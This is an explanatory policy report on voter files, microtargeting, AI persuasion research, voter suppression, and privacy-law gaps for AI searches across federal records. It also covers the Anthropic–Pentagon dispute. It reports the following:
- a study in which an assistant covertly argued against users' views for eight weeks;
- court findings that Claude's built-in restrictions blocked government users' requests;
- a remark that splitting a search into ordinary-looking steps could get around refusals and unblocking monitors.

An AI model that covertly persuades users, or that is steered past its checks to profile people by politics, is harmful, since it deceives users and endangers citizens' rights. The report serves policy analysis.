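Voter file vendors start with each state's list of registered voters. Every state also records who voted in each election, though not whom they voted for. Some states register voters by party, and many record which party's primary a person voted in. The vendors put the lists into one format and try to keep track of people who move.

Next it attaches consumer data. Pew Research Center's *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics* (2018) lists magazine subscriptions and hunting and fishing licenses, as well as home prices and mortgage amounts from credit bureaus and card companies. Campaigns add what their own canvassers learn.

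Political groups use models to estimate what the records do not show. In December 2025, the political data group Murmuration surveyed 8,002 registered voters about laws that make voting easier. It trained a program to predict their answers from the demographic, consumer and voting data it holds on all registered voters. The program gives people, including those who were not surveyed, a score from 0 to 100 that estimates how likely they are to support such laws. The California Republican Party's *Modeled Scores* describes similar scores for party support and likely turnout for every registered voter in the state.

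According to FLS's *Voter Information*, a guide to the Republican Party's database, the party score relies first on registration, then on primary ballots, donations and canvassers' notes, and last on national models. Illinois has no party registration, so its formula uses the last three primaries. Someone who voted in at least two Republican primaries and no Democratic ones is labeled a "Hard Republican".

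*Hacking the Electorate* (Hersh, 2015) argues that campaigns learn about voters mainly from a few kinds of public records. Campaigns therefore know more about voters in states that record party or race, and they concentrate on mobilizing the groups they can identify. Hersh also found that these records are a poor guide to who is open to persuasion. Consumer data may have become more useful since then. The Democratic vendor TargetSmart says in *What the VoterBase Update Means for 2026 Campaigns* that new consumer data improved its models, with the biggest data gains among younger voters, voters of color and urban precincts. This is a sales claim, but it is plausible for young voters because they have little voting history.

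### How accurate the files are

Pew Research Center asked five vendors to find 3,985 members of its survey panel in their files. Each vendor found between 50% and 79% of them, and 91% appeared in at least one file. Pew then compared the files with what the panelists had said about themselves.

| Trait | Share of matched panelists the files got right |
|---|---|
| Party | 59% to 76% |
| Race or ethnicity | 74% to 85% |
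| Household income, in one of four bands | 30% to 46% |

Random guesses would put 25% of people in the right income band, so the consumer data added little to income estimates. Party predictions were right 67% of the time on average. The best file identified 85% of Democrats but only 70% of Republicans. Turnout scores could be far off. One vendor gave the quarter of panelists it rated least likely to vote an average 27% chance of voting in 2016, but 68% of them voted, according to Pew Research Center. Panelists are more politically engaged than most people, which probably explains part of that gap.

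Newer studies report similar accuracy. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) estimated voters' party partly from how their precinct voted in 2020. Its estimates were correct for 73.4% of voters whose party was already known. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) found that the race labels in a commercial file were about 85% accurate. The samples differ too much to show a trend, but neither result suggests a large improvement since 2018.

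The identifying details in voter files are much better than the predictions. Mira (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of a National Voter Registration File Using Administrative Records*, ran a vendor's 2020 file of 200 million registrations through the Census Bureau's linkage system, which assigned a person key to 97.8% of them. About 7.1 million people had more than one registration, and about 1.2 million registrations belonged to people who had died before the vendor obtained the state's list. These errors are in the vendor's file and may not be in the official rolls. The linkage rate suggests that an agency with comparable reference files could attach its records to nearly every voter, though the rate does not measure how many links are correct.

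### Does more personal data make a message more persuasive?

Ben Tappin and colleagues tested this in 2022 with two issue campaigns, one on an immigration bill and one on a universal basic income. According to MIT News' *Study*, more than 23,000 people first watched different video ads so the researchers could learn which ads worked on whom. Over 5,000 others then saw the best ad overall, a random ad, or an ad that a program had matched to between one and four of their traits. Matching on one trait, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. Matching on more traits added no further benefit. The benefit of matching varied a lot between the two issues and shrank in a second experiment.

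Language models can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a stock of ads. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 tailor messages to participants using up to nine self-reported traits. These messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, compared with 6.20 for a generic message, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave GPT-4 false traits, the effect fell to 3.12 points, significantly below the generic message. A campaign that tailors messages using a voter file full of errors could therefore be less persuasive than one that sends everyone the same message.

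*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of personal data from that of a persuasive model. The 76,977 British participants each chatted with one of 19 models about political issues.

| Change to the model | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving it or training it on personal data | 0.43 |
| Telling it to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
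| Choosing replies with a program trained to predict persuasion, open models | 2.32 |
| The same for commercial models | 0.63 |

The personal data were better than most campaigns could get. In one version, the model was given each person's current opinion on the issue and their explanation of it, while tax and benefit files contain only indirect clues to either. Another set of experiments, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found shifts of 2.5 to 4 points and no evidence that tailored messages worked better than a generic one.

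Some studies do suggest that tailoring makes messages more persuasive. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found a small, consistent advantage for ads that matched people's personalities, and estimated that better matching would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. But it measured how persuasive people said the ads were, not whether the ads changed their minds. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of such ads. *Sensed but Not Told*, a 2026 paper, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 argued better than human debaters when it knew its opponent's demographics. Tailoring may therefore help in some settings, but the largest test found an effect of less than half a point, and federal agencies do not hold personality scores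 on the public.

### Persuasive models still have to reach voters

Models persuade well without a detailed file on the person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters who had helped choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its advantage over debaters who had extra coaching disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, which suggests it won by supplying more information. In a 2024 election experiment described in AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale.

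Those participants had agreed to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 registered voters and gave them four weeks to get used to an assistant. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

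Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single conversation moved them by 0.36. On a hypothetical ballot question, the hidden persuasion had an effect of about 1 point, which could be chance, and the single conversation had an effect of 21 points. The hidden persuasion had few opportunities to work. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts, 40% of its targets never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The study did not vary how much the assistant knew about its users, but better records would not have made them bring up basic income.

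Ordinary campaigns also struggle to hold people's attention. The political scientists Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments with real campaigns and found that most attempts to persuade voters failed. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, though traditional methods currently scale better.

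### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British firm that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, is the usual example of how powerful detailed data can be, though the scandal over its work did not show that the resulting ads changed many votes. The firm obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app that also collected information about quiz-takers' friends. This showed how easily a company could take personal data for politics without people's knowledge. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, examined the firm's files and reported in 2020 that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and widely available software, and that some of its own staff doubted its predictions.

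### What federal records would add

No experiment has tested tax or benefit records in a campaign, so these ratings are inferences from the evidence above and from how officials have used the records elsewhere.

| Federal record | To persuade | To mobilize | To discourage, challenge or intimidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Slightly, on taxes | Little beyond past turnout | Helps someone threaten an audit |
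| Benefits | Perhaps, on cuts to a program | Helps find eligible people who are not registered | Helps someone threaten a person's income |
| Health | Perhaps, on health policy | Helps find people who need a mail ballot | Helps someone threaten exposure |
| Family links | Slightly | Helps recruit relatives to encourage each other | Helps someone threaten immigrant relatives |
| Citizenship history | Little | Helps find new citizens | Supplies grounds for a challenge, even if out of date |

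Benefit and health records are the federal records most likely to help campaigns persuade voters. A campaign that knew who was on Medicaid could tell only those people about a proposed cut to the program. Tappin and colleagues found that this kind of targeting, based on a single relevant trait, worked. But campaigns can already approximate it with age, neighborhood and a survey question, and a letter showing that the campaign knew about someone's illness could repel that person.

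Federal files would help more with mobilization, because they cover people whom voter files miss. A list of recently naturalized citizens, for example, would identify possible new voters. An agency can use such records for a neutral purpose such as offering voter registration, which federal law already requires of state public assistance offices, but giving the list to only one party would favor that party.

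A sender can also influence people by revealing what it knows about them from records. In a 2006 Michigan experiment, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer mailed people their own household's voting record and their neighbors', and promised to send an updated list after the election. Turnout rose from about 30% to 38%, a very large effect for a letter. The mailing used public records and no prediction. A letter that quoted someone's tax return or a parent's immigration file could discourage them from voting, though nobody has measured how much.

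### Does suppression need less accuracy than persuasion?

Removing voters from the rolls takes less accurate data than persuading them, partly because a removal has a much larger effect on each person it reaches. Suppose a campaign uses a perfect list to contact 1,000 of its opponent's supporters, and 1% switch sides. The margin changes by 20 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Now suppose someone challenges 1,000 registrations, 60% of them belonging to the opponent's supporters and 40% to the challenger's own side, and 10% of those people fail to vote as a result. The opponent loses 60 votes and the challenger's side loses 40, which also changes the margin by 20. These numbers are invented, but they show how challenges based on a list only slightly better than chance at identifying party could change the margin as much as persuasion based on a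 perfect list.

The second reason is that a challenge can succeed even when its stated grounds are false, whereas a persuasive message fails if it rests on a wrong guess. A wrong claim that someone is ineligible can still keep them from voting if they miss a letter or cannot find a document. Florida's felon list and the SAVE searches both led officials to remove eligible people this way, whether or not anyone intended it. Morse and colleagues point out that federal law requires lengthy procedures before officials can remove a voter who seems to have moved, but gives relatively little protection to citizens caught in a search for noncitizens.

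Private groups have used inaccurate lists to challenge voters en masse, with limited success. Before Georgia's Senate runoffs in January 2021, True the Vote helped challenge more than 250,000 voters who appeared to have moved. A federal judge later wrote that its list "utterly lacked reliability", but ruled that the challenges were not illegal intimidation. The voting rights group Fair Fight appealed. Most counties rejected the challenges, so a crude list achieves little if officials insist on evidence. Such a list also includes the challenger's own supporters, and using it attracts attention. Someone who wanted to remove only opponents without being noticed would need accurate party data.

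Intimidation requires some accuracy, but only about the few people being threatened. In 1972, White House counsel John Dean gave the IRS commissioner a list of hundreds of George McGovern's staff and donors and asked him to investigate them. The commissioner did not act on it. Compiling the list required no prediction because the targets had openly supported a candidate. Their tax files would have provided the leverage. Fear can also spread to people who are not on any list. Judge Young found that officials intended this when they singled out a few foreign students for deportation. No one knows how many voters a threat would keep from voting, partly because researchers cannot ethically run the experiment.

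Ads that discourage voting are closer to persuasion. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) tracked the Facebook ads that a national sample saw before the 2016 election and checked who voted. The ads went disproportionately to nonwhite people in minority-heavy counties of swing states. Among people with similar characteristics, 65.9% of those who saw a suppression ad voted, compared with 67.8% of those who did not. The estimated drop among the main targets was much larger, at 17 points, but less precise.

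The study was not a randomized experiment, and turnout among people who saw the suppression ads was not significantly lower than among people who saw no political ads. Its definition of suppression also includes attacks on a voter's preferred candidate and promotion of third parties. Its national figure of 4.7 million lost votes, about 1.9% of American adults, assumes that every adult saw such an ad. A randomized test of a large anti-Trump ad campaign in 2020, by Aggarwal et al. (2023), found that differences in its effect on turnout were likely modest. The evidence therefore supports the claim about lower accuracy for removals, but not for ads. Even so, the suppression ads targeted people by race and location, which an advertiser could approximate with Facebook's own interest categories, without a government file.

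### Known uses of federal data, and the legal limits

No public evidence shows that any campaign has used individuals' federal tax, benefit, health or immigration records to target voters. The closest known case is the Voter Data Agreement that a DOGE team member signed with an advocacy group in 2025. Investigators have found no evidence that Social Security data reached the group.

Campaigns lawfully use some federal data. *Hacking the Electorate* (2015) reports that they use published census statistics to target neighborhoods and file open-records requests for other government data. Vendors license change-of-address records from the Postal Service, and the Federal Election Commission publishes donors' names, though nobody may use them to solicit contributions. Information also passes from campaign databases into government. When constituents ask a member of Congress for help, the office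 often links their details to the same records that campaigns use for targeting.

The Hatch Act of 1939 is the main law against using federal office to help a campaign. It bars most executive branch employees, but not the president or vice president, from using their authority to affect an election and from engaging in political activity on duty. An employee who breaks it can be fired, fined or barred from federal employment for up to five years, but the Act does not punish a campaign that receives government data. It defines political activity as activity aimed at the success or failure of a party, candidate or partisan group, so an official who gives a party a list of Medicaid patients to help it win clearly violates the Act. But an official who searches the same records for ineligible voters can describe the work as law enforcement, and investigators would have to prove a partisan aim.

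State limits on voter files mostly restrict commercial use. California, for example, forbids commercial uses but allows political, journalistic, scholarly and governmental ones, so campaigns can use its file to profile voters. States have less power to restrict groups that search the rolls for errors. In 2024 a federal appeals court struck down Maine's limits on how such groups could use and publish its voter file, because federal law requires states to make public their records of how they maintain voter lists.

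## Whether existing safeguards cover records combined by AI models

No public evidence shows that a federal official has used a language model to search several agencies' records for people with particular politics. A hypothetical case helps show whether the law would allow such a search.

Suppose an official at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wants a list of people likely to support a protest movement against deportations. The official gives a language model access to tax returns at the IRS, earnings records at the Social Security Administration, Medicaid enrollment at the health department, passport applications at the State Department, and border crossings at DHS. The official also buys phone location data from a private broker. Without anyone moving or copying the five databases, the model queries each one, compares the results, and returns 5,000 names, each with a score and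 a short explanation.

| Rule | Settled | Still open to argument |
|---|---|---|
| System of records | The five databases qualify | Whether the new list does, if officials never look people up in it by name |
| Matching program | The search is not one | Very little |
| Need to know | Covers only DHS's own records | Whether the official's duties include this search |
| Routine use | Needs advance public notice and a compatible purpose | How close the two purposes must be |
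| Law enforcement request | Must specify the records and the enforcement activity in writing | Whether one request can cover everyone in a database |
| First Amendment records | The ban applies even outside a system of records | Whether a predicted view counts, and how far the law enforcement exception reaches |
| Fourth Amendment | Police generally need a warrant to demand a week of phone location records | Whether an agency may buy similar data without one |

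### The list and the databases behind it

The five databases are systems of records because their agencies look people up in them by name or number every day. The Privacy Act therefore restricts disclosure of the records, even when someone asks for them in plain English.

The new list is a harder case. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan argues that the definition of a system of records does not account for natural language queries, which can find people by their traits. The problem predates AI, as a federal commission reported in 1977 that the Veterans Administration had produced lists of names for another agency by searching for psychiatric diagnosis, age and other attributes.

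In 1996 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a file is a system of records only if the agency actually searches it by name, and that being able to do so is not enough. If the DHS official asks only for the 50 most likely supporters in Ohio, the list may fall outside the definition. DHS would then not have to announce it in the *Federal Register*, and the people on it would have no right to see their entries. This gap would probably close once DHS started to act on the list, because officers who investigate people usually look them up by name.

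### Why the search is not a matching program

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers any "computerized comparison" of certain records. Its definition does not mention copying, so a search is not exempt just because it leaves the databases in place. But a search for political profiling falls outside the law because its purpose is unrelated to federal benefits or payrolls.

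DHS would have to follow the law's approval and verification steps if the same official used the same model to find people wrongly receiving Medicaid, but not if the official used it to find political supporters.

### Whether an exception allows the disclosure

The need-to-know exception could let the official see DHS's border records, but only if the official's duties require it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that agencies have stretched this exception and rarely have to justify the need. Agencies also don't have to include these internal disclosures in their accounts of who received a record. The exception does not cover the other four agencies' records unless the official also works for those agencies, as some DOGE staff did.

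Each of the other agencies could instead claim a routine use. Courts disagree about how closely the new purpose must resemble the original one. The appeals court in Washington has asked only whether the disclosure would frustrate the purpose for which the agency collected the information. In 1989, the appeals court in Philadelphia required a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the two purposes. An agency collects passport applications to issue passports, so a search for protesters should fail the Philadelphia test but is less certain to fail the Washington one.

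Some of the routine uses that agencies have published are very broad. One, for example, lets the Transportation Department disclose records from a system of consumer complaints about trucking safety to foreign governments for counterterrorism. A president can also have many agencies add the same routine use at once. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to let the Treasury receive records to prevent improper payments, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) supplied the wording for the routine use. A new routine use about protest supporters would attract attention, so an official would more likely rely on an existing one that refers to security threats.

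The law enforcement exception also fits poorly, because it requires a specific written request, such as one for the passport files of ten people suspected of assaulting officers. A request to search everyone's files for signs that they support a protest arguably specifies nothing, and such support is not a crime.

The Act covers disclosure "by any means of communication", and a score derived from a tax return reveals something about the return. DHS might still argue that the other agencies disclosed nothing because the official saw only names and scores, but that argument looks weak. Tax records also have their own confidentiality law, which has no exception for finding protesters.

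### Whether a predicted view is a First Amendment record

The Privacy Act's ban on maintaining records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights is the strongest barrier to the search. In 1980 the appeals court in Washington held, in a case about a videotape of an employee meeting, that the ban applies even to records outside a system of records. DHS therefore could not avoid the ban by never searching the list by name. Deleting the list quickly might not avoid it either, because the Act defines "maintain" to include collecting and using information.

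A government lawyer could argue that a score is a guess about someone's attitude and does not describe anything the person did. An opponent could cite the 1975 guidelines in which OMB included political beliefs among the protected rights and told agencies to interpret those rights as broadly as is reasonable. The second argument is stronger, because the list exists only to identify people by their political beliefs.

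The question may not matter much in practice. If the location data show that a phone was at a rally, and the model's explanation includes this, the explanation itself describes how someone exercised the right to assemble. The government's argument is strongest when the model relies only on facts such as age, income and address, which are also the least reliable signs of a person's politics.

The ban's law enforcement exception is a bigger loophole. DHS could say that some of the movement's members obstruct arrests and that it needs to know who supports them. Courts decide such claims case by case.

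### Data that agencies buy

The Supreme Court left open in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) whether the Constitution requires a warrant for a purchase like the official's. Investigators in that case had compelled phone companies to hand over 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records without a warrant. The Court ruled 5–4 that obtaining seven days or more of such records is a search, which generally requires a warrant, and noted that a person's movements can reveal political associations. Agencies have argued that buying data on the open market is different because the seller is willing and any other customer could buy it.

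The argument is weak on privacy grounds, since the data reveal the same movements either way. Precedent gives it more support, because the Court called its ruling narrow and kept its older cases on business records. Courts also have not settled whether combining records the government already holds can itself be a search.

According to an article that Trahan's office quotes, the government has bought data on 98 million users of a prayer app. Civilian agencies also buy data for less alarming reasons. The Labor Department signed a $1.2 billion contract with the data company LexisNexis to prevent unemployment fraud, and later reduced it to $528 million. Trahan's office argues that agencies under deadline pressure buy from brokers partly because the Privacy Act makes it hard to get data from other agencies.

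The Privacy Act generally covers purchased data once an agency adds them to a system of records. It also requires agencies, where practicable, to collect information directly from the person it concerns if it could lead to a decision against that person. Neither rule requires a judge to approve the purchase.

### Federal rules on AI use

OMB's April 2025 memorandum on federal AI use, M-25-21, requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, have humans oversee it, and offer people a way to appeal.

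The DHS official could claim that the list is not high-impact because an officer would review each name before acting. DHS used similar reasoning to exempt ELITE, its map of people to arrest. The claim would be weak here, since nobody would be investigating these 5,000 people if the model had not chosen them. But DHS would make the first decision about whether its own system is high-impact. Its chief AI officer could also waive individual safeguards, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. People outside the government generally cannot sue to enforce the memorandum.

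### What someone on the list could do in court

A teacher who learned that she was on the list would be unable to win damages under the Privacy Act unless the list had cost her money, because of two Supreme Court rulings. One of them, *Doe v. Chao* (2004), concerned a man seeking black lung benefits whose Social Security number the Labor Department had disclosed.

*FAA v. Cooper* (2012) began with a search much like those agencies run today. The Transportation Department gave the Social Security Administration the names of about 45,000 pilots in northern California. Social Security compared them with its benefit records and returned a spreadsheet, which led investigators to Stanmore Cooper, a pilot who had hidden his HIV infection from aviation officials. A lower court found that the agencies had violated the Privacy Act, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that Cooper could not recover damages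 for emotional distress. One reason was that Congress had never acted on a 1977 recommendation to allow such damages.

To have standing to sue, the teacher must also show that the list caused her a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had labeled people as possible terrorists or criminals because their first and last names matched names on a Treasury Department list. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them seek damages because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses, but it ruled against 6,332 others because the label had stayed in the bureau's own files. DHS could likewise argue that a list it never shared injured nobody.

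The teacher has a better argument about the records the model searched, because most of the appeals judges in the Social Security case against DOGE treated unauthorized access as a real injury. It is still unsettled whether that reasoning applies if only software read her file.

The Privacy Act does not clearly let courts stop an unlawful disclosure, so plaintiffs have relied on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Courts have used the APA to rule against the SAVE overhaul and DOGE's access to personnel records. However, one appeals court has suggested that the Privacy Act's own remedies may rule out APA suits in cases like these. The APA also applies only to final agency decisions, and DHS could describe the search as one employee's query rather than a final decision.

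All of these remedies depend on the teacher finding out about the list. Internal watchdogs might discover it first, but they are weaker than they were. Trump fired 17 inspectors general days into his second term, according to Trahan's office, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. He also removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs. Even before these removals, GAO reported in 2022 that privacy was not the main job of most senior privacy officials at the 24 largest agencies.

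### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

An AI company can forbid such a search in its contract with the government. The value of this safeguard became a public issue in 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had a dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's version of Anthropic's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In talks that began in fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

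Anthropic argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) supported the company in court with a brief on how much data agencies collect and how AI tools add to the danger.

The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. It objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. The America First Policy Institute argued that a company embedded in military systems should not hold "a private veto", because elected leaders, unlike corporations, answer to the public for military decisions.

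The Pentagon's point about accountability is reasonable, but its assurance about surveillance rules out only what the law prohibits. For example, the hypothetical search of purchased data, run for a stated law enforcement purpose, might be hard to prove illegal, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would then allow it.

Anthropic's ban was not a strong safeguard either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that it was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it with technology or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The government version of Claude included a monitor that scored the risk of each request, but the monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Claude's training might lead it to refuse some requests, but an official could probably get around a refusal by splitting the search into ordinary-looking steps.

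On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused to accept the Pentagon's demands by its deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the Pentagon had acted under two procurement laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin of San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, and again in her final decision on August 27. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the government, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

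The appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the label under the other law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority saw a real security risk, partly because restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential.

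On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive branch.

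At the height of the dispute, OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, allowing use for all lawful purposes. After criticism, OpenAI announced added wording in early March that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses purchased personal data. It also said that it would keep its own safety software running and involve employees with security clearances. The wording on purchased data prohibits more than current law clearly does. But because the wording covers only intentional surveillance, the Pentagon could say that a search had another aim, and that would be hard to challenge.

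Neither company's terms with the Pentagon would bind the DHS official, because DHS has its own suppliers. The official could also run a freely downloadable model without involving any company.

### Proposals to change the Privacy Act

Senator Ron Wyden's Privacy Act Modernization Act of 2025 would extend the law to any information that an agency could reasonably link to a person. It would also allow punitive damages and damages for nonfinancial harm. The February 2026 blueprint from Trahan's office builds on that bill and goes further. The table compares the blueprint with the gaps that the hypothetical search exposed.

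| Gap | What the blueprint proposes | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| A list that nobody searches by name may escape the rules | Cover all personal information an agency processes | DHS would have to publish the purpose of the list |
| A president can create new purposes by executive order | Let only Congress authorize purposes | The official would need a statute |
| Agencies interpret need to know and routine use broadly | Replace both with a list of purposes in law | Much harder to justify |
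| The matching law covers only benefits, personnel and payroll | Add inference and other methods, but in the same programs | None |
| Agencies can buy personal data without a judge's approval | Vet the data sets centrally and publish the approvals | The purchase would be public but still possible |
| Courts cannot compensate distress or clearly order deletion | Allow both | The teacher could win a useful remedy |
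| Watchdogs depend on the president | Send logs of high-risk searches to an office under Congress | Outsiders might notice the search |

The change to executive orders addresses demands like the one the Agriculture Department made in May 2025, when it cited Trump's order on information silos and demanded that every state hand over the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of food stamp applicants and recipients. Lawsuits have obstructed that effort.

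The blueprint's largest omission is law enforcement. It mainly concerns civilian agencies and does not try to resolve the special problems of police, immigration or intelligence work, so DHS could still claim its list was pertinent to an investigation. To close that gap, Congress could require DHS to show evidence of a specific crime before recording anyone's politics. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate, would do more about purchased data by requiring a court order in many cases. EPIC proposes that agencies obtain people's consent before training AI on their records, but this would not affect the hypothetical official, who only uses an existing model to search the records.

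Tighter limits could make fraud harder to catch. A person who draws benefits under a false identity will not consent to having records compared, and new schemes can appear faster than Congress passes laws. In 2017, OMB relied on routine uses to let agencies share records quickly after a data breach. Under the blueprint, Congress would have to authorize that kind of sharing. EPIC would keep the need-to-know exception but require each use to be reasonably necessary and proportionate. That would be less disruptive, but agencies would still judge their own needs.

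The existing rules already slow useful work. According to Trahan's office, agencies often take months or years to update their public notices, even for low-risk changes. The blueprint would therefore drop the consent requirement for low-risk uses and concentrate the strictest rules on high-risk ones. This answers much of the objection, because Congress could approve a search for duplicate benefits in advance without approving a search for protesters. Congress would also have to rate the risk of every purpose for which agencies use personal data, which would be a huge task, and it has not restructured the Privacy Act since 1974. Trahan hopes to advance the debate in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

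### Technical controls

Agencies can prevent duplicate benefits without pooling names. The National Accuracy Clearinghouse finds people who receive food stamps in more than one state. Each state's software converts names, birth dates and Social Security numbers into codes before sending them. The same details always produce the same code, so the clearinghouse can find matches without holding the details. It began operating in February 2024 and had reached 11 states by late 2025. Every state is supposed to join by October 2027.

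This method, called privacy-preserving record linkage, protects people if someone steals the central file, as long as the thief cannot generate the codes. If the codes are made from Social Security numbers alone, a thief who can generate them could quickly try all one billion possible nine-digit numbers. The method also does not restrict why records are matched, so two agencies could use it to compare a list of protesters with a list of taxpayers.

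EPIC also recommends differential privacy, which adds small random errors to published statistics so that nobody can learn much about any one person. It works for an official who wants to know how many people in a county receive Medicaid. Giving the model only such statistics would prevent the hypothetical search, but it would also stop a fraud investigator who needs names.

Access controls deal more directly with why officials use data. Trahan's office suggests that officials apply for permission to carry out a particular task, such as detecting duplicate payments, and receive only the data needed for it. In Estonia, agencies must publish a legal basis for every automated request from one government database to another. A similar rule would require the DHS official to name a law that authorizes the search. This would stop an official who answered honestly, but an official could still get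 around the rule by claiming to be looking for fraud.

Query logs could show that an official lied about the purpose of a search. A useful log would record the official's instructions, each query the model sent, the records it received and the names it returned. Language models may make abuse easier to prove, because an official who types "find likely supporters of this movement" has written down the purpose. A careful official would use more neutral words, so an auditor would also need to check which traits the model used to rank people.

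Someone outside the official's chain of command would have to read the log. But sending complete logs to Congress would create another sensitive store of information about individuals, which members could misuse for their own political purposes. The oversight office could instead receive the instructions and queries with names removed, and request the names only when it found signs of an unlawful search.
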